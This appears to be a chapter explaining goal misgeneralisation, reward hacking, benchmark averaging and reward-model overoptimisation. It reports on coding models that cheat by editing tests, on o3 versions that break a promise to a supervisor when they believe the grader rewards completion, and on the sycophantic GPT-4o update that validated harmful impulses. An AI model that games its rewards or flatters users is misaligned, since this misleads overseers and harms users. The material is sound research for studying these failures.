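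Language models can also learn the wrong goal from correct examples. Shah and colleagues gave a model ten examples of evaluating expressions such as x + y − 3. Each expression had exactly two unknowns, and the model first asked the user for their values. When the researchers asked for 6 + 2, the model asked, "What's 6?" In *Measuring Reward Hacking and Reasoning-Answer Decoupling Under Position-Confounded Optimization* (2026), the correct answer was always option A during training, and the model learned to choose option A for its position.

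Nothing in training showed the agent that the coin mattered, so one could still blame the designers. Koch and colleagues concede that it may seem unreasonable to expect the agent to work this out. But they expect complex, realistic tasks to contain many such coincidences, and designers may not notice them. A designer who had checked the coin reward on imagined trajectories would have found nothing wrong with it.

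### Designing a test that separates them

To tell the goals apart, an engineer lists those that would have earned a similar return in training, then looks for a situation where they would lead to different behaviour. The situation should otherwise resemble training, and the intended goal must still be achievable, so that a failure can't be explained by difficulty.

It also helps to know how an agent with the wrong goal would score. In a made-up example, a coin-seeker gets the coin in 95% of levels wherever it is, and a runner hits a randomly placed coin in 55%. The coin-seeker is then only 1.7 times as likely as the runner to get the coin, while the runner is nine times as likely to miss it. If the engineer puts the coin on a side path where the runner would touch it only 5% of the time, the coin-seeker becomes 19 times as likely to get it. The return is then strong evidence about the agent's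 goal, even though the reward is the same as in training.

Moving the coin does not show whether the agent learned to run to the right or to reach the wall at the end of the level. To distinguish these goals, Langosco and colleagues made the wall passable. The agent ran through it all 114 times it got there, which supports the view that it had learned to run right.

They also examined the critic, a part of the system that predicts future reward and guides training. The critic gave its highest values to positions just before the wall, and the coin made no discernible difference to those values. An engineer who inferred the agent's goal from the critic would have predicted that the agent would stop at the wall.

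Sometimes a longer test is enough to reveal a wrong goal. Shah and colleagues trained an agent to collect apples while monsters chased it. It could also pick up shields, which earned nothing but destroyed any monster that hit the agent. In training, each attempt lasted 25 steps and monsters were almost always around, so collecting shields made sense. In attempts of 200 steps, the agent often destroyed all the monsters and then kept collecting shields at the expense of apples. An agent trained on 100-step attempts, which included periods without monsters, behaved properly.

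### Moving a few coins during training

Training can also include situations that separate the goals. Langosco and colleagues found that placing the coin at random in just 2% of training levels greatly reduced goal misgeneralisation, and a larger share reduced it further.

The effect on the average return would be tiny. Suppose a coin-seeker and a runner both complete every ordinary level, and the runner hits 55% of the moved coins. With 2% of the coins moved, the coin-seeker averages 10 points a level and the runner averages

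0.98 × 10 + 0.02 × 5.5 = 9.91

The two would look almost identical on a training graph. The training algorithm can still learn from the difference, and an engineer can see it by plotting the levels with moved coins separately.

A little variety in training is not always enough to prevent agents from learning the wrong goal. In another maze experiment, Langosco and colleagues trained agents to find cheese in the upper right corner, then widened the region where the cheese could appear. The agents kept using location as a guide until the region was quite large.

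*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) describes a way to steer training towards informative situations. Regret is the difference between the best possible return in a situation and the return the agent gets. A runner has high regret on levels where it misses the coin, so a program that selects high-regret levels gives the runner more of those levels. The paper reports that this helps reduce goal misgeneralisation.

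A person can also supply the missing information directly. Armstrong and colleagues' method uses unlabelled images from the new levels to propose two rewards, one for the coin and one for reaching the right-hand end. A person then chooses between two pictures that show what each would reward. After more training with the chosen reward, the agent got the coin in 71.70% of levels. But the algorithm is proprietary, so other researchers cannot easily check the result.

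### Lost skill or another goal

An agent that earns a low return in a new situation may have lost its skill, or it may be skilfully pursuing a different goal. In their presentation slides, Langosco and colleagues show a CoinRun agent whose view they corrupted by changing the contrast. They class its failure as a loss of skill, unlike that of the agent that clears every obstacle and runs past the coin.

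Shah and colleagues compared the two kinds of failure in one simulated world. An agent had to visit coloured spheres in a particular order, gaining reward for each correct sphere and losing it for each wrong one. During training, it learned to follow a partner that knew the order. When the researchers turned the agent's view upside down, it got stuck near the top of the map. When they gave it a partner that visited the spheres in the wrong order, it navigated around the obstacles and followed the partner, losing more and more reward. Acting at random would usually have earned 0 or 1. A total reward far below that is evidence that the agent is skilled but has the wrong goal, because an incompetent agent would rarely do so badly.

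Langosco and colleagues quantified the distinction on a grid of squares. They compared how probable a path would be if the agent were heading for some square with how probable it would be if the agent were only reacting by a fixed rule to what was directly ahead. For a path to the goal's old position, they calculated a 99.99% probability that the agent was goal-directed. For an agent that wandered at random unless it crossed a memorised route, the probability was 6.7%.

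An agent that reached the correct goal also scored 99.99%, so the calculation shows only that the agent had some goal, and the return shows whether it was the right one. The researchers wrote the rules for these paths themselves and warn that the calculation quickly becomes impractical in large environments.

Shah and colleagues propose a test of capability that applies more widely, though they call it provisional. They count a system as capable of a task if a little extra training or a better prompt gets it to perform well faster than learning from scratch would. If a runner starts collecting moved coins after a few practice levels, it probably already had the skills to do so.

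### What reward hacking shows about motive

Similarly, a system that exploits its reward may not want reward. In the 2022 essay *Reward is not the optimization target*, AI alignment researcher Alex Turner argued that reward strengthens whatever computations led to it, which need not include any aim of getting reward. The essay defines a "reward optimizer" as an agent that reliably prefers getting reward without completing the task over completing the task without getting reward.

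Turner later applied this argument to language models. Suppose a coding model copies the expected test results into its program instead of solving the problem. It may be aiming for a high score, following a habit that worked in training, or treating the tests as the task. Each motive can produce the same program, so we can't identify the motive from the program alone. The statement "I need a higher reward" is ambiguous too, since the model may just mean that it should do well.

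Tampering with the reward would be better evidence. Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, gives the example of a model that secretly changes its own reward to always get a perfect score of 100. Turner notes that a model in Anthropic's experiments almost never did this, even after training that gradually encouraged it.

The opposite view is worth taking seriously because Turner's essay covers only methods that strengthen rewarded actions directly. *When is reward ever the optimization target* reports a reply from the writer Gwern that reward is the target for a broad range of algorithms. For example, a program that predicts the reward from each option and picks the highest is designed to seek reward.

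Language models have also learned about rewards and graders before reinforcement learning begins. If thinking about the grader helps a model score well, training can strengthen that habit. Turner accepts this and now considers reward optimisation more likely than in 2022, but still predicts that ordinary training will not produce it spontaneously.

*Demand characteristics* offers a third explanation, in which models reason about what a test is meant to check and training reinforces this reasoning because it happens to earn reward. This explanation doesn't require the models to have a hidden or harmful goal.

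### Changing what a model believes about its grader

Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, designed a test similar to moving the coin. A model that does what its developers want and one that does what its grader rewards behave alike as long as the grader rewards what the developers want. To tell the two apart, the researchers trained one copy of a model on invented documents stating that the grader rewards finishing the task by any means, while OpenAI's leadership wants honesty. They trained a second copy on documents stating the reverse.

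The team tested saved versions of OpenAI's o3 model from a training run without safety training. Each version had to promise a supervisor not to use a file-editing tool that it needed to complete a coding task.

| Version of o3 | Broke the promise: grader rewards completion | Broke the promise: grader rewards honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

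The late version's honesty depended heavily on what it believed the grader rewarded. In coding tests about harmless style choices, such as single or double quotation marks, the model also became more likely to side with the grader during training. Its preferences among the other parties, such as users and OpenAI's leadership, changed comparatively little.

Højmark and colleagues also tested two models that Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had trained on coding tasks. Both models had learned to cheat by editing the tests. The team measured how far each model's behaviour shifted towards the grader's preference for one choice of coding style. Training that led to cheating raised the average shift from 33 to 86 percentage points in gpt-oss-120b, but only from 2 to 15 in Kimi K2.5.

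The increases support the view that learning to hack rewards can make a model more responsive to its grader. But two models that cheated in the same way differed greatly in how responsive they were to the grader, so cheating alone reveals little about motive. Højmark and colleagues also note that a model could learn a narrow trick, such as always skipping difficult tests, without any general tendency to seek reward.

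Their evidence about o3 comes from a single training run, and the invented documents may have changed more than the intended beliefs. Their definition also covers a model that values the grader's approval for its own sake and one that seeks approval to protect another goal. A habit of working out what a test is meant to measure, which *Demand characteristics* describes, could produce the same results. To separate these motives, researchers would need to test the model in situations where the motives lead to different actions, such as when it believes that nobody will grade its work.

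## Atari averages: misleading totals across games and runs

A published score for a reinforcement learning method is usually an average over many attempts, several training runs and often dozens of games. For each training run, researchers train a new agent from scratch with different random numbers. The average can misrepresent how the agents perform even if every reward in it is sound.

Many of these habits grew up around the Arcade Learning Environment, a collection of more than 50 games for the Atari 2600 console. Points mean different things in different games, so researchers convert them to a human-normalised score:

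(agent's points − random player's points) ÷ (average human's points − random player's points)

On the normalised scale, random play scores 0 and an average human scores 1. If random play earns 100 points in a game and an average human earns 300, an agent that earns 200 points has a normalised score of 0.5, and one that earns 10,100 has a score of 50.

Scores that large can dominate an average. In an invented example, an agent's normalised scores on five games are 0.1, 0.1, 0.2, 0.2 and 10. The mean is 2.12, which suggests the agent plays twice as well as a human, but on four of the five games it reaches at most a fifth of the human level. The median, 0.2, is closer to the typical game. However, it would still be 0.2 if the agent scored 0 on its two worst games.

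*Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* (Agarwal, Schwarzer and colleagues, 2021) reports that two algorithms, DreamerV2 and M-IQN, scored above 50 on the game James Bond, on a scale where 1 is human-level play. In a benchmark of 55 games, one score of 50 adds about 0.91 to the mean, almost as much as human-level play on every game would.

### A hundred runs instead of five

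Agarwal and colleagues' main case study was Atari 100k, a benchmark that gives an agent two to three hours of play on each of 26 games. Most published results came from three or five training runs, and a few from 10 or 20. The team trained five well-known algorithms 100 times on every game, and repeatedly sampled a few of those runs to see what a paper with fewer runs might have reported.

The medians varied so much that comparing algorithms on a few runs could easily rank them in the wrong order. For example, published medians put an algorithm called OTR ahead of one called DER, but the larger experiment suggested that DER may be better. Many researchers believed that 20 or 30 runs were enough, but the median on this benchmark needed 50 to 100. Even with 100 runs on each side, two medians for the same algorithm could differ by 20%.

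Results on other benchmarks were similarly uncertain. The paper that introduced M-IQN claimed a higher median than an older algorithm, Rainbow, and researchers considered C51 substantially better than DQN, an early Atari algorithm. In both cases the two algorithms' plausible ranges overlapped heavily. The handful of runs per game had therefore not settled which algorithm was better, though the overlap doesn't prove that they were equally good. On Procgen, a set of 16 games, one method had only a 40–50% chance of beating the method it was reported to improve on.

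More runs take a lot of computing time. According to Agarwal and colleagues, five runs on each of 50 Atari games take more than 1,000 days on a single graphics processor. *SoK* (2026), a review of reinforcement learning for cybersecurity, found that 38 of 66 papers did not discuss multiple runs or the variation between them.

A few runs may also produce similar results by chance. In *CRAX* (2026), a benchmark for safe reinforcement learning, the uncertainty range on two tasks was wider with 20 runs than with three, because the first three happened to have similar results.

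Establishing a gain half as large takes about four times as many runs. *What Broke & Why* (2026), which covers reinforcement learning for language models, calculates that establishing a gain of 5 percentage points takes about 16 runs of each method, and a gain of 2 points takes about 99.

*Memory or a Clock?* (2026) separates three sources of uncertainty: differences between training runs, the choice of test maps, and luck in individual test attempts. Extra training runs reduce only the first. Reducing the second requires more test maps, and reducing the third requires more attempts.

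### Reporting the best run

Some papers reported the highest score an agent reached at any time in training, or the best of several runs. The paper on an algorithm called CURL used such a rule and reported a higher median score for CURL than for another algorithm, DER. When Agarwal and colleagues scored DER by the same rule, it did far better than CURL's published result, and their evidence strongly favoured DER.

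Smith and Winkler (2006), in *The Optimizer's Curse*, explain why a score selected for being the highest tends to be too high. Suppose three options all have a true value of 0, and each estimate has a random error with a standard deviation of 1. Any single estimate is correct on average, but the highest of the three is 0.85 on average, so whoever picks that option should expect its true value to fall short of the estimate by that amount.

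The exaggeration grows with more candidates. The highest-scoring of 20 equally good agents looks about 1.9 standard deviations better than it is. If every agent really succeeds on 60% of tasks and the measurement noise has a standard deviation of 5 percentage points, the winner will appear to succeed on about 69%, even if nobody cheats and no agent finds a loophole.

The effect is smaller when the candidates' true values differ. Smith and Winkler's 2007 correction to their original table gives figures for three options with evenly spaced true values. If the values are one standard deviation apart, the expected disappointment is 0.54, and the highest estimate belongs to the best option 73% of the time. If they are three standard deviations apart, the figures are 0.07 and 98%. Picking the top scorer can therefore be a good decision even though its score is too high.

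Smith and Winkler correct the estimates with a Bayesian adjustment, which they describe as "disciplined skepticism". It moves each estimate towards the value expected before measurement, and moves it further when the measurement is noisier. If the agents' true success rates average 60% and vary as much as the noise does, a measured 69% becomes an estimate of 64.5%.

For AI agents, a simpler remedy is often to test the winner again and report only the new result. This removes the effect of luck in the first test. Judging the training method also requires new training runs, because an ordinary method sometimes produces an unusually good agent.

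### Interquartile means, intervals and profiles

Agarwal and colleagues recommend the interquartile mean as the main summary. It pools the scores from all games and runs, drops the lowest and highest quarters, and averages the rest. Suppose the agent in the five-game example gets the same scores in each of four runs, 20 in all. Dropping five from each end leaves three scores of 0.1 and seven of 0.2, with a mean of 0.17. If the two worst games fell to zero, the interquartile mean would fall to 0.14, while the median would stay at 0.2. The interquartile mean also varies less than the median from one small set of runs to another.

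A second summary, the optimality gap, measures how far scores fall short of a target, usually a score of 1, which is human level. Scores above the target count as zero shortfall.

| Measure | Value in the example | What it can hide |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 2.12 | Weak games behind one enormous score |
| Median | 0.2 | How bad the scores below the middle are |
| Interquartile mean | 0.17 | Anything in the lowest and highest quarters |
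| Optimality gap | 0.68 | Gains above the human level |

The team uses bootstrap intervals to show how uncertain a summary is. For each game, a program randomly draws as many runs as the researchers have, with replacement, so some runs can appear more than once and others not at all. It then recalculates the summary. It repeats this thousands of times, and the middle 95% of the results form the interval. In tests on Atari 100k, these intervals worked well with ten runs per game but were too narrow with three.

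A bootstrap interval shows how much the summary might change with new runs, not how much the agents differ from one another. With enough runs, the interval for the mean becomes very narrow even if half the agents fail.

A performance profile keeps more of the detail by plotting, for every score τ, the share of runs that scored above τ. In the example, all the runs score above 0.05, 60% above 0.15 and only 20% above 1, so a reader can see that the agent beats humans on few games, but not which ones.

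Profiles can also explain why two summaries disagree. Compared with Rainbow, an algorithm called IQN had a larger share of runs above any threshold score of 2 or more, but a smaller share above lower thresholds. Someone who wants very high scores may prefer IQN, and someone who wants fewer weak games may prefer Rainbow.

### Rare disasters

Ignoring extreme scores is useful when one easy game dominates a mean, but it can be dangerous when the extremes are failures. Suppose robot A scores 90 on every attempt, while robot B scores 100 on 95% of attempts and −100 on the other 5%, when it breaks something. Both have a mean of 90. The median and the interquartile mean are 90 for A and 100 for B, so B ranks higher on both even though it sometimes breaks things.

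Patterson, Neumann and colleagues (2023), in *Empirical Design in Reinforcement Learning*, found such failures with DQN in nearly every simple environment they tried. In a cliff-walking task, a few agents learned to jump off the cliff immediately, every time. In another task, PuddleWorld, about 5% of training runs went very badly. At that rate, a set of ten runs would include no failures about 60% of the time, since 0.95¹⁰ is about 0.6. A researcher would need 59 runs for a 95% chance of seeing at least one. If all ten runs went well, bootstrapping can't reveal the problem, because it only resamples those ten runs.

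Patterson and colleagues therefore warn against using the interquartile mean as a way to do fewer runs of one task. They consider it most useful across a collection of games, some trivial and others nearly impossible, and report that its inventors intended it for that use.

Even the standard deviation can hide failures. In *Performance Variation in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Tanaka and Mahmood (2026) trained 100 agents to swing up a pendulum using PPO, a common algorithm. About 30% failed, but the usual band of one standard deviation around the mean lay entirely above their scores. No individual agent's learning curve matched the average curve.

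They propose reporting the range from the 5th to the 95th percentile and drawing the actual learning curves of the agents at the 5th, 50th and 95th percentiles. Patterson and colleagues suggest a tolerance interval, a range meant to contain a stated share of all the agents an algorithm could produce, such as 90%. The interval is wider when there are few runs, but unlike a confidence interval, it doesn't shrink towards zero as runs accumulate. Conditional value at risk, a measure from finance, averages only the worst outcomes. For the worst 5% of attempts, it is 90 for robot A and −100 for robot B.

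These measures still depend on where the cut-off lies. The range from the 5th to the 95th percentile would miss a disaster that happens once in 100 runs. The mean counts rare disasters if they appear in the sample, but the reward determines how much weight they get, as the indifference points for driving rewards showed.

Sometimes the variation doesn't affect the comparison. On five Atari games, Tanaka and Mahmood found that Rainbow's near-worst runs generally beat DQN's near-best. Rainbow's higher average was therefore good evidence that it was the better algorithm, although its results varied about as much as DQN's.

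### Combining the parts of a score

Even a single attempt may receive several scores, which a formula combines into one. *DMAIC-Bench* (Peng, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 language-model agents on 97 simulated industrial quality projects. An agent analyses data in stages and must stop or change course when a check shows that the next analysis would be invalid. For example, if inspectors can't agree on which circuit boards are faulty, the agent should not use their reject counts to judge the production line.

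The reward combines four scores: how many of the required analyses the agent ran, how many of its analyses were required, how accurate its numbers were, and how often it chose the right next step. The formula takes their harmonic mean (the number of scores divided by the sum of their reciprocals), which gives low scores more influence than an ordinary mean does. Scores of 0.8, 0.8, 0.8 and 0.2 have an ordinary mean of 0.65 but a harmonic mean of about 0.46. Penalties for misusing a method or opening withheld data then reduce the result.

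The researchers recalculated the ranking with 11 other formulas, and it barely changed. Ten kept the same top three and moved no agent more than two places. The eleventh, which counted only the choice of next step, kept the leader and two of the top three but moved five agents by two or three places.

The ranking was stable, but the total did not describe the agents well. At comparable points in the projects, they chose correctly 92% of the time when they should continue, but only 19% of the time when they should stop or change course. No agent got more than 25% of the stop-or-change decisions right, although total rewards ranged from 0.38 to 0.66. Across all the projects, continuing was correct for 248 of the 300 decisions, so an agent that always continued would be right 83% of the time.

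The 19% figure is strict because it counts any forbidden calculation as an error, even if the agent then disregards the result. Human experts read a sample of the final reports and estimated that agents acted on invalid evidence in 47% of the cases where they should have stopped or changed course.

The total also hid a large change in behaviour. When the instructions made clear that a justified early stop counted as finishing, the accuracy of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra rose from 23% to 79% on decisions to stop or change course, but fell from 82% to 67% on decisions to continue. Its average reward rose only from 0.66 to 0.72.

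Averaging over attempts can hide unreliability in the same way. Suppose one agent has a 50% chance of solving each task on any attempt, and another always solves half the tasks and never solves the rest. Both succeed in 50% of attempts. Over three attempts, the first agent solves 87.5% of tasks at least once but only 12.5% every time, while the second solves 50% at least once and the same 50% every time. Peng and colleagues report both measures. Depending on the agent, every decision was right in at least one of three attempts on 23–37% of tasks, and in all three on 10–29%.

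The formula matters more on other benchmarks. Gilda and Gilda (2026), in *Position*, ranked 54 language models on ten tests from a Stanford University leaderboard, first by average score and then by worst score. No model made the top five in both rankings.

*Are Performance-Optimization Benchmarks Reliably Measuring Coding Agents?* (Chen, Sun and colleagues, 2026) compared two tests of how much coding agents can speed up software. The tests ranked 9 of the 28 pairs of entries in opposite orders, partly because one test's scoring rule gave an entry's ten worst tasks between 58.5% and 82.8% of the weight. Limiting the penalty for a poor result on a task changed the rank of six of the eight entries.

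By contrast, *ATLAS* (2026), a test of how language models handle long texts, ranked 26 models in almost the same order whether it used ordinary, harmonic or geometric means. The choice of mean affects rankings little when the same models are strong on most parts of a test, but much more when models have different weaknesses or a few extreme scores largely determine the average.

### Why researchers still use averages

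Researchers often cannot rank methods without combining their scores in some way. Across many games, one method is rarely ahead at every score level, so performance profiles usually cross. With a full table of scores, each reader has to decide how much each game should count.

The plain mean has the advantage of using every score and estimating the expected return that training is meant to maximise. Patterson and colleagues consider it a sensible summary when most of the variation comes from a highly random environment rather than from differences between agents.

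A model's mean score doesn't depend on which other models are in the comparison. *How Hard Is It to Rig a Benchmark?* (2026) describes how a Stanford leaderboard replaced win rates with mean scores in 2025, partly because a model's win rate, the share of comparisons it wins against the others, changes with the set of models. The same paper found the mean to be among the easiest rules to manipulate, because large gains on a few tasks can be enough to change the order.

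Ranking models by their worst score penalizes hidden weaknesses more, but a model that excels on nine tests out of ten is then ranked only by its score on the tenth. Gilda and Gilda accept that this is too cautious for many purposes, but recommend it as the default where safety is critical. They also ask researchers always to state which ranking rule they used and why.

Agarwal and colleagues recommend reporting the interquartile mean with a bootstrap interval when comparing methods across many games. They also recommend reporting performance profiles, the optimality gap and the probability that one method beats another on a randomly chosen game. That probability ignores the size of the win, so it cannot replace the other measures. They ask researchers to publish the score from every run so that readers can look for failures the summary leaves out.

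## GPT-4o in April 2025: approval scores and flattery

A chatbot's scores come partly from people, unlike scores in games and driving simulators, which come from programs. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, and withdrew the update within days. The new version had scored well before its release, but it was sycophantic, meaning it flattered users and agreed with them too readily.

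OpenAI explained the episode in two posts, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* and, on 2 May, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). According to the second post, the model flattered users but also validated doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. *The User Is Always… a Genius!* describes a test reported by Bloomberg, in which someone pretended to have an eating disorder and asked for affirmations, and ChatGPT replied with lines celebrating hunger.

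### A reward from thumbs up and down

OpenAI trains its chat models on several reward signals at once, such as whether an answer is correct, helpful and safe, and whether users like it. The April update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. OpenAI says this signal is often useful because a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong.

The update also changed how the model used fresher data and its memory of past conversations. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

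An example with invented numbers shows how that can happen. A frank answer scores 0.8 on the main signal and 0.5 on user approval, while a flattering answer scores 0.6 and 0.9. If the main signal has 80% of the weight, the frank answer wins by 0.74 to 0.66. If its weight drops to 60%, the flattering answer wins by 0.72 to 0.68, so training now favours flattery even though neither signal has changed.

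### What each test showed

Before a release, OpenAI runs the new model on fixed sets of test questions, which it calls offline evaluations. Experts also spend time talking to the model. The company then runs an A/B test, in which it gives a small share of users the new version and compares their reactions with those of other users.

| Evidence before the launch | What it showed | Effect on the decision |
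|---|---|---|
| Offline evaluations | Generally good results, including on behaviour | Favoured launching |
| A/B test | The users who tried the model seemed to like it | Decided the matter |
| Expert testers | Some felt that the behaviour was slightly off, and some worried about tone and style | Outweighed by the user results |
| Sycophancy evaluation | Nothing, because the release process did not include one | None |

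The experts did not explicitly report sycophancy, although OpenAI staff had discussed the risk for some time. The safety tests that could block a launch mostly concerned direct harm by malicious users, so they were unlikely to detect a model that was too agreeable to ordinary users.

The A/B test was also not a fully independent check, because its measures included the thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks that the update had used as a reward. A model trained partly on those clicks should do well on them whether it has become more helpful or more flattering. The test also measured which of two answers users preferred and how much they used the model, but flattery could improve both results too.

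OpenAI had to choose between these results and a few people's impressions. It launched the update and later called that "the wrong call". The decision was understandable, because a company that held back every update an expert found slightly odd might release very few. In another invented example, 95% of updates are sound and the rest are sycophantic. A sound update pleases users in an A/B test 90% of the time and a sycophantic one 80%, so a good result raises the probability that the update is sound only to 95.5%. Experts feel uneasy about 10% of sound updates and 50% of sycophantic ones. If they feel uneasy about an update that did well in the test, the probability that it is sound falls to about 81%.

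On those numbers the update is probably still sound, but a 19% chance of a serious fault is high for a product with 500 million weekly users. The sensible response to a vague warning is to run a more specific test. Testers could ask the same question twice, with the user taking the opposite side the second time, and count how often the model agrees with both. *Do Large Language Models Get Caught in Hofstadter-Mobius Loops?* (2026) cites research in which models endorsed both sides of moral conflicts, depending on which one the user presented.

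### The rollback and the new rules

OpenAI began releasing the update on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. It monitored user feedback and internal data over the weekend and concluded by Sunday that the model's behaviour was unacceptable. Late that night, OpenAI changed the system prompt (the standing instructions the model receives with every conversation) to limit the harm quickly. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

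OpenAI then changed its release rules so that problems with hallucination, deception, reliability or personality can block a launch, even if the only evidence is qualitative and the A/B results look good. The company also promised to add sycophancy evaluations, give hands-on testing more weight and, for some updates, let volunteers try the model first.

In its first post, OpenAI said the flattery came from focusing too much on short-term feedback, and that it would give more weight to users' long-term satisfaction. Long-term satisfaction is probably closer to what the company wants, but it still measures approval. Someone who follows bad advice may stay satisfied with it for a long time.

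### How a reward model learns from comparisons

A thumbs-up rates one answer at a time, but reward models usually learn from people's choices between two answers to the same prompt. The reward model's network gives each answer a score, r. The Bradley–Terry model, a formula published in 1952, converts the difference between two scores into the probability that a person prefers answer A to answer B:

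P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

If A scores 2 and B scores 1, the predicted probability that the person chooses A is 73%. Training adjusts the network to give the choices people actually made the highest probability it can, usually by minimising the average penalty, −log P, over all the choices. The penalty here is 0.31 if the person chose A and 1.31 if they chose B, so a surprising choice changes the network more. Adding 10 to every score would not change the predictions, because they depend only on the differences between scores.

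The network learns whatever predicts people's choices, including their biases. *Do Large Language Models Get Caught in Hofstadter-Mobius Loops?* summarises a study by Sharma and colleagues, who analysed comparisons collected by Anthropic and found that people were more likely to prefer answers that matched the user's beliefs.

Training can greatly amplify a small bias of this kind, even with a penalty for departing from the starting policy. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes such a penalty as typical. If the penalty has strength λ and r is an answer's reward, the best policy multiplies each answer's original probability by e^(r/λ), then rescales the probabilities to add up to 1.

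Suppose people choose a flattering answer over an equally good frank one 60% of the time. The reward model then scores the flattering answer higher by log(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41. With λ at 0.1, training multiplies the odds of flattery by about 58. A model that gave the flattering answer 10% of the time would now give it about 86% of the time. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) analyses how biased comparisons lead to a biased reward and then to a more agreeable model, and proposes a change to training that prevents the increase.

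### A large model in place of people

It would be very expensive to have people judge enough answers to show when training on a learned reward stops helping. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton used a model instead of people. They treated the scores of a reward model with 6 billion parameters, which they called the gold model, as the truth. The gold model judged 100,000 pairs of answers, and they trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on up to 90,000 of those judgements. The smaller models supplied the proxy reward, and the researchers tracked the gold score separately.

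They optimised the proxy with best-of-n selection, which generates n answers from an unchanged model and returns the one with the highest proxy score, and with reinforcement learning, which changes the model.

One of the researchers' test questions was the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" Out of 10 answers, the one with the highest proxy score was "A sponge", with a proxy score of 0.23 and a gold score of 0.48. Out of 100, it was a confused sentence about a tornado, with a proxy score of 0.90 and a gold score of −0.34. Out of 30,000, it was a description of a pothole, which scored well on both. Results for single questions are erratic, so the researchers averaged over many.

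To measure how far optimisation had moved the policy π from the initial policy π₀, they used the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

KL = Σ π(y) · log(π(y)/π₀(y))

The sum runs over all possible answers y. It is zero if the two policies are identical and grows as the new policy favours answers that the old one rarely gave. For best-of-n selection, the paper uses the formula KL = log n − (n − 1)/n, which gives about 1.4 for 10 answers and 5.9 for 1,000. The distance in the fitted curves is d = √KL. The gold score, R, measured from the initial policy's average, followed

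- best-of-n: R = d(α − βd)
- reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β log d)

The constants α and β depend on the reward model and the method. Roughly, α sets how fast the gold score rises at first, and β sets how strongly further optimisation lowers it.

The best-of-n curve peaks where its slope, α − 2βd, is zero, which is at d = α/(2β). The gold score there is α²/(4β). With the invented values α = 1 and β = 0.2, the peak is at d = 2.5, where KL is 6.25 and the gold score is 1.25. Reaching that distance takes about 1,400 answers. With 60,000 answers, d is about 3.16 and the gold score falls to 1.16, although the selected answer's proxy score is at least as high as before.

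The reinforcement learning curve peaks at d = e^(α/β − 1). With α = 1 and β = 0.5, the peak is at about d = 2.7, where the gold score is about 1.36. The curve's formula cannot hold very close to d = 0, where its slope is infinite.

The researchers chose the best-of-n formula from experiments with up to 1,000 answers, and it predicted the results for up to 60,000, which makes it more convincing than a curve fitted afterwards. Larger reward models and more comparisons led to higher gold scores, but with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons the reward models were barely better than guessing. A KL penalty worked much like stopping early and did not measurably raise the gold score at a given KL distance.

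As in the small worlds Karwowski and colleagues studied, early gains in the proxy are better evidence than late ones that a system is doing its task. Finding the point where task performance peaks requires some gold scores.

The experiment used GPT-3 models, so its numbers are now mainly of historical interest. Gao and colleagues measured the gap between a reward model and its judge. They noted, but did not measure, a possible gap between the judge's choices and what people really want, which was the error that mattered most in the GPT-4o case. A reward model that perfectly predicted ChatGPT users' clicks would match its judge and could still reward flattery.

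### What later work found

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the reinforcement learning curve also fits newer methods that learn directly from comparisons, without a separate reward model. Retraining the reward model on fresh human judgements slows the decline, but Wang and colleagues' survey of reward hacking reports that each round helps less than the one before.

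*Better Call Reward* (2026) gives a recent example from legal reasoning. Between steps 15 and 45 of training, the average proxy reward rose from −0.35 to −0.09, while accuracy on 84 held-out questions fell from 50% to 33%. By the end, the model had lost 43 percentage points of accuracy on a set of 320 questions. Its answers had become 86 words longer on average, with more citations and legal jargon.

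More comparisons help, but slowly. In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) repeated the gold-model experiment with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and up to 300,000 comparisons. The highest gold score grew roughly with √(log M), where M is the number of comparisons, although log M fitted almost as well. If the gain were exactly proportional to √(log M), going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 would make the gain only about 40% larger.

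How often the proxy differs greatly from the goal also matters here. These errors are heavy-tailed if very large ones are rare but still much more common than under a bell curve. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) proved in *Catastrophic Goodhart* that with heavy-tailed errors, a policy can earn an arbitrarily high proxy reward while its KL divergence from the starting policy stays close to zero and its true reward is no better than at the start.

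For example, suppose the starting policy gives one worthless answer once in a million attempts, and the reward model mistakenly scores it at 10,000. If training makes that answer appear once in a thousand attempts, the average proxy reward rises by about 10. The KL divergence from the starting policy is about 0.006, compared with 0.19 for picking the better of two answers, so a KL penalty hardly discourages the change. The quality of the other 999 answers in 1,000 is unchanged.

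The outcome is much better if the errors are light-tailed and independent of true quality. Weakening the penalty can then raise true quality without limit, provided that true quality has no upper limit. Kwa and colleagues examined two reward models, and the evidence mostly pointed to light tails. They also searched for text that one of the models greatly overrated. The best example they found was so improbable that producing it 1% of the time would require a KL divergence of about 13 and raise the average reward by less than 0.03. But they doubt that real errors are independent of quality, and future reward models may have heavier tails.

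*Whether or Where?* (Gui, Shao and colleagues, 2026) showed that best-of-n selection can do worse than picking at random even when the scoring errors follow a bell curve. This happens if the errors are largest for bad answers, because the very highest scores then go mostly to bad answers that were overrated by chance.

They also checked how common such failures are, using 13 reward models on five kinds of task with 32 answers to each prompt. In 59 of the 65 combinations, the top eighth of answers by score were correct at least as often as the average answer. For those models and tasks, a high score was useful evidence, at least up to 32 answers. All six exceptions were on programming problems. With one reward model, accuracy peaked when it chose between two answers and was 6 percentage points lower when it chose from 32. With another, accuracy fell from the start, and the highest-scoring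 of 32 answers was correct 17 percentage points less often than a random answer.

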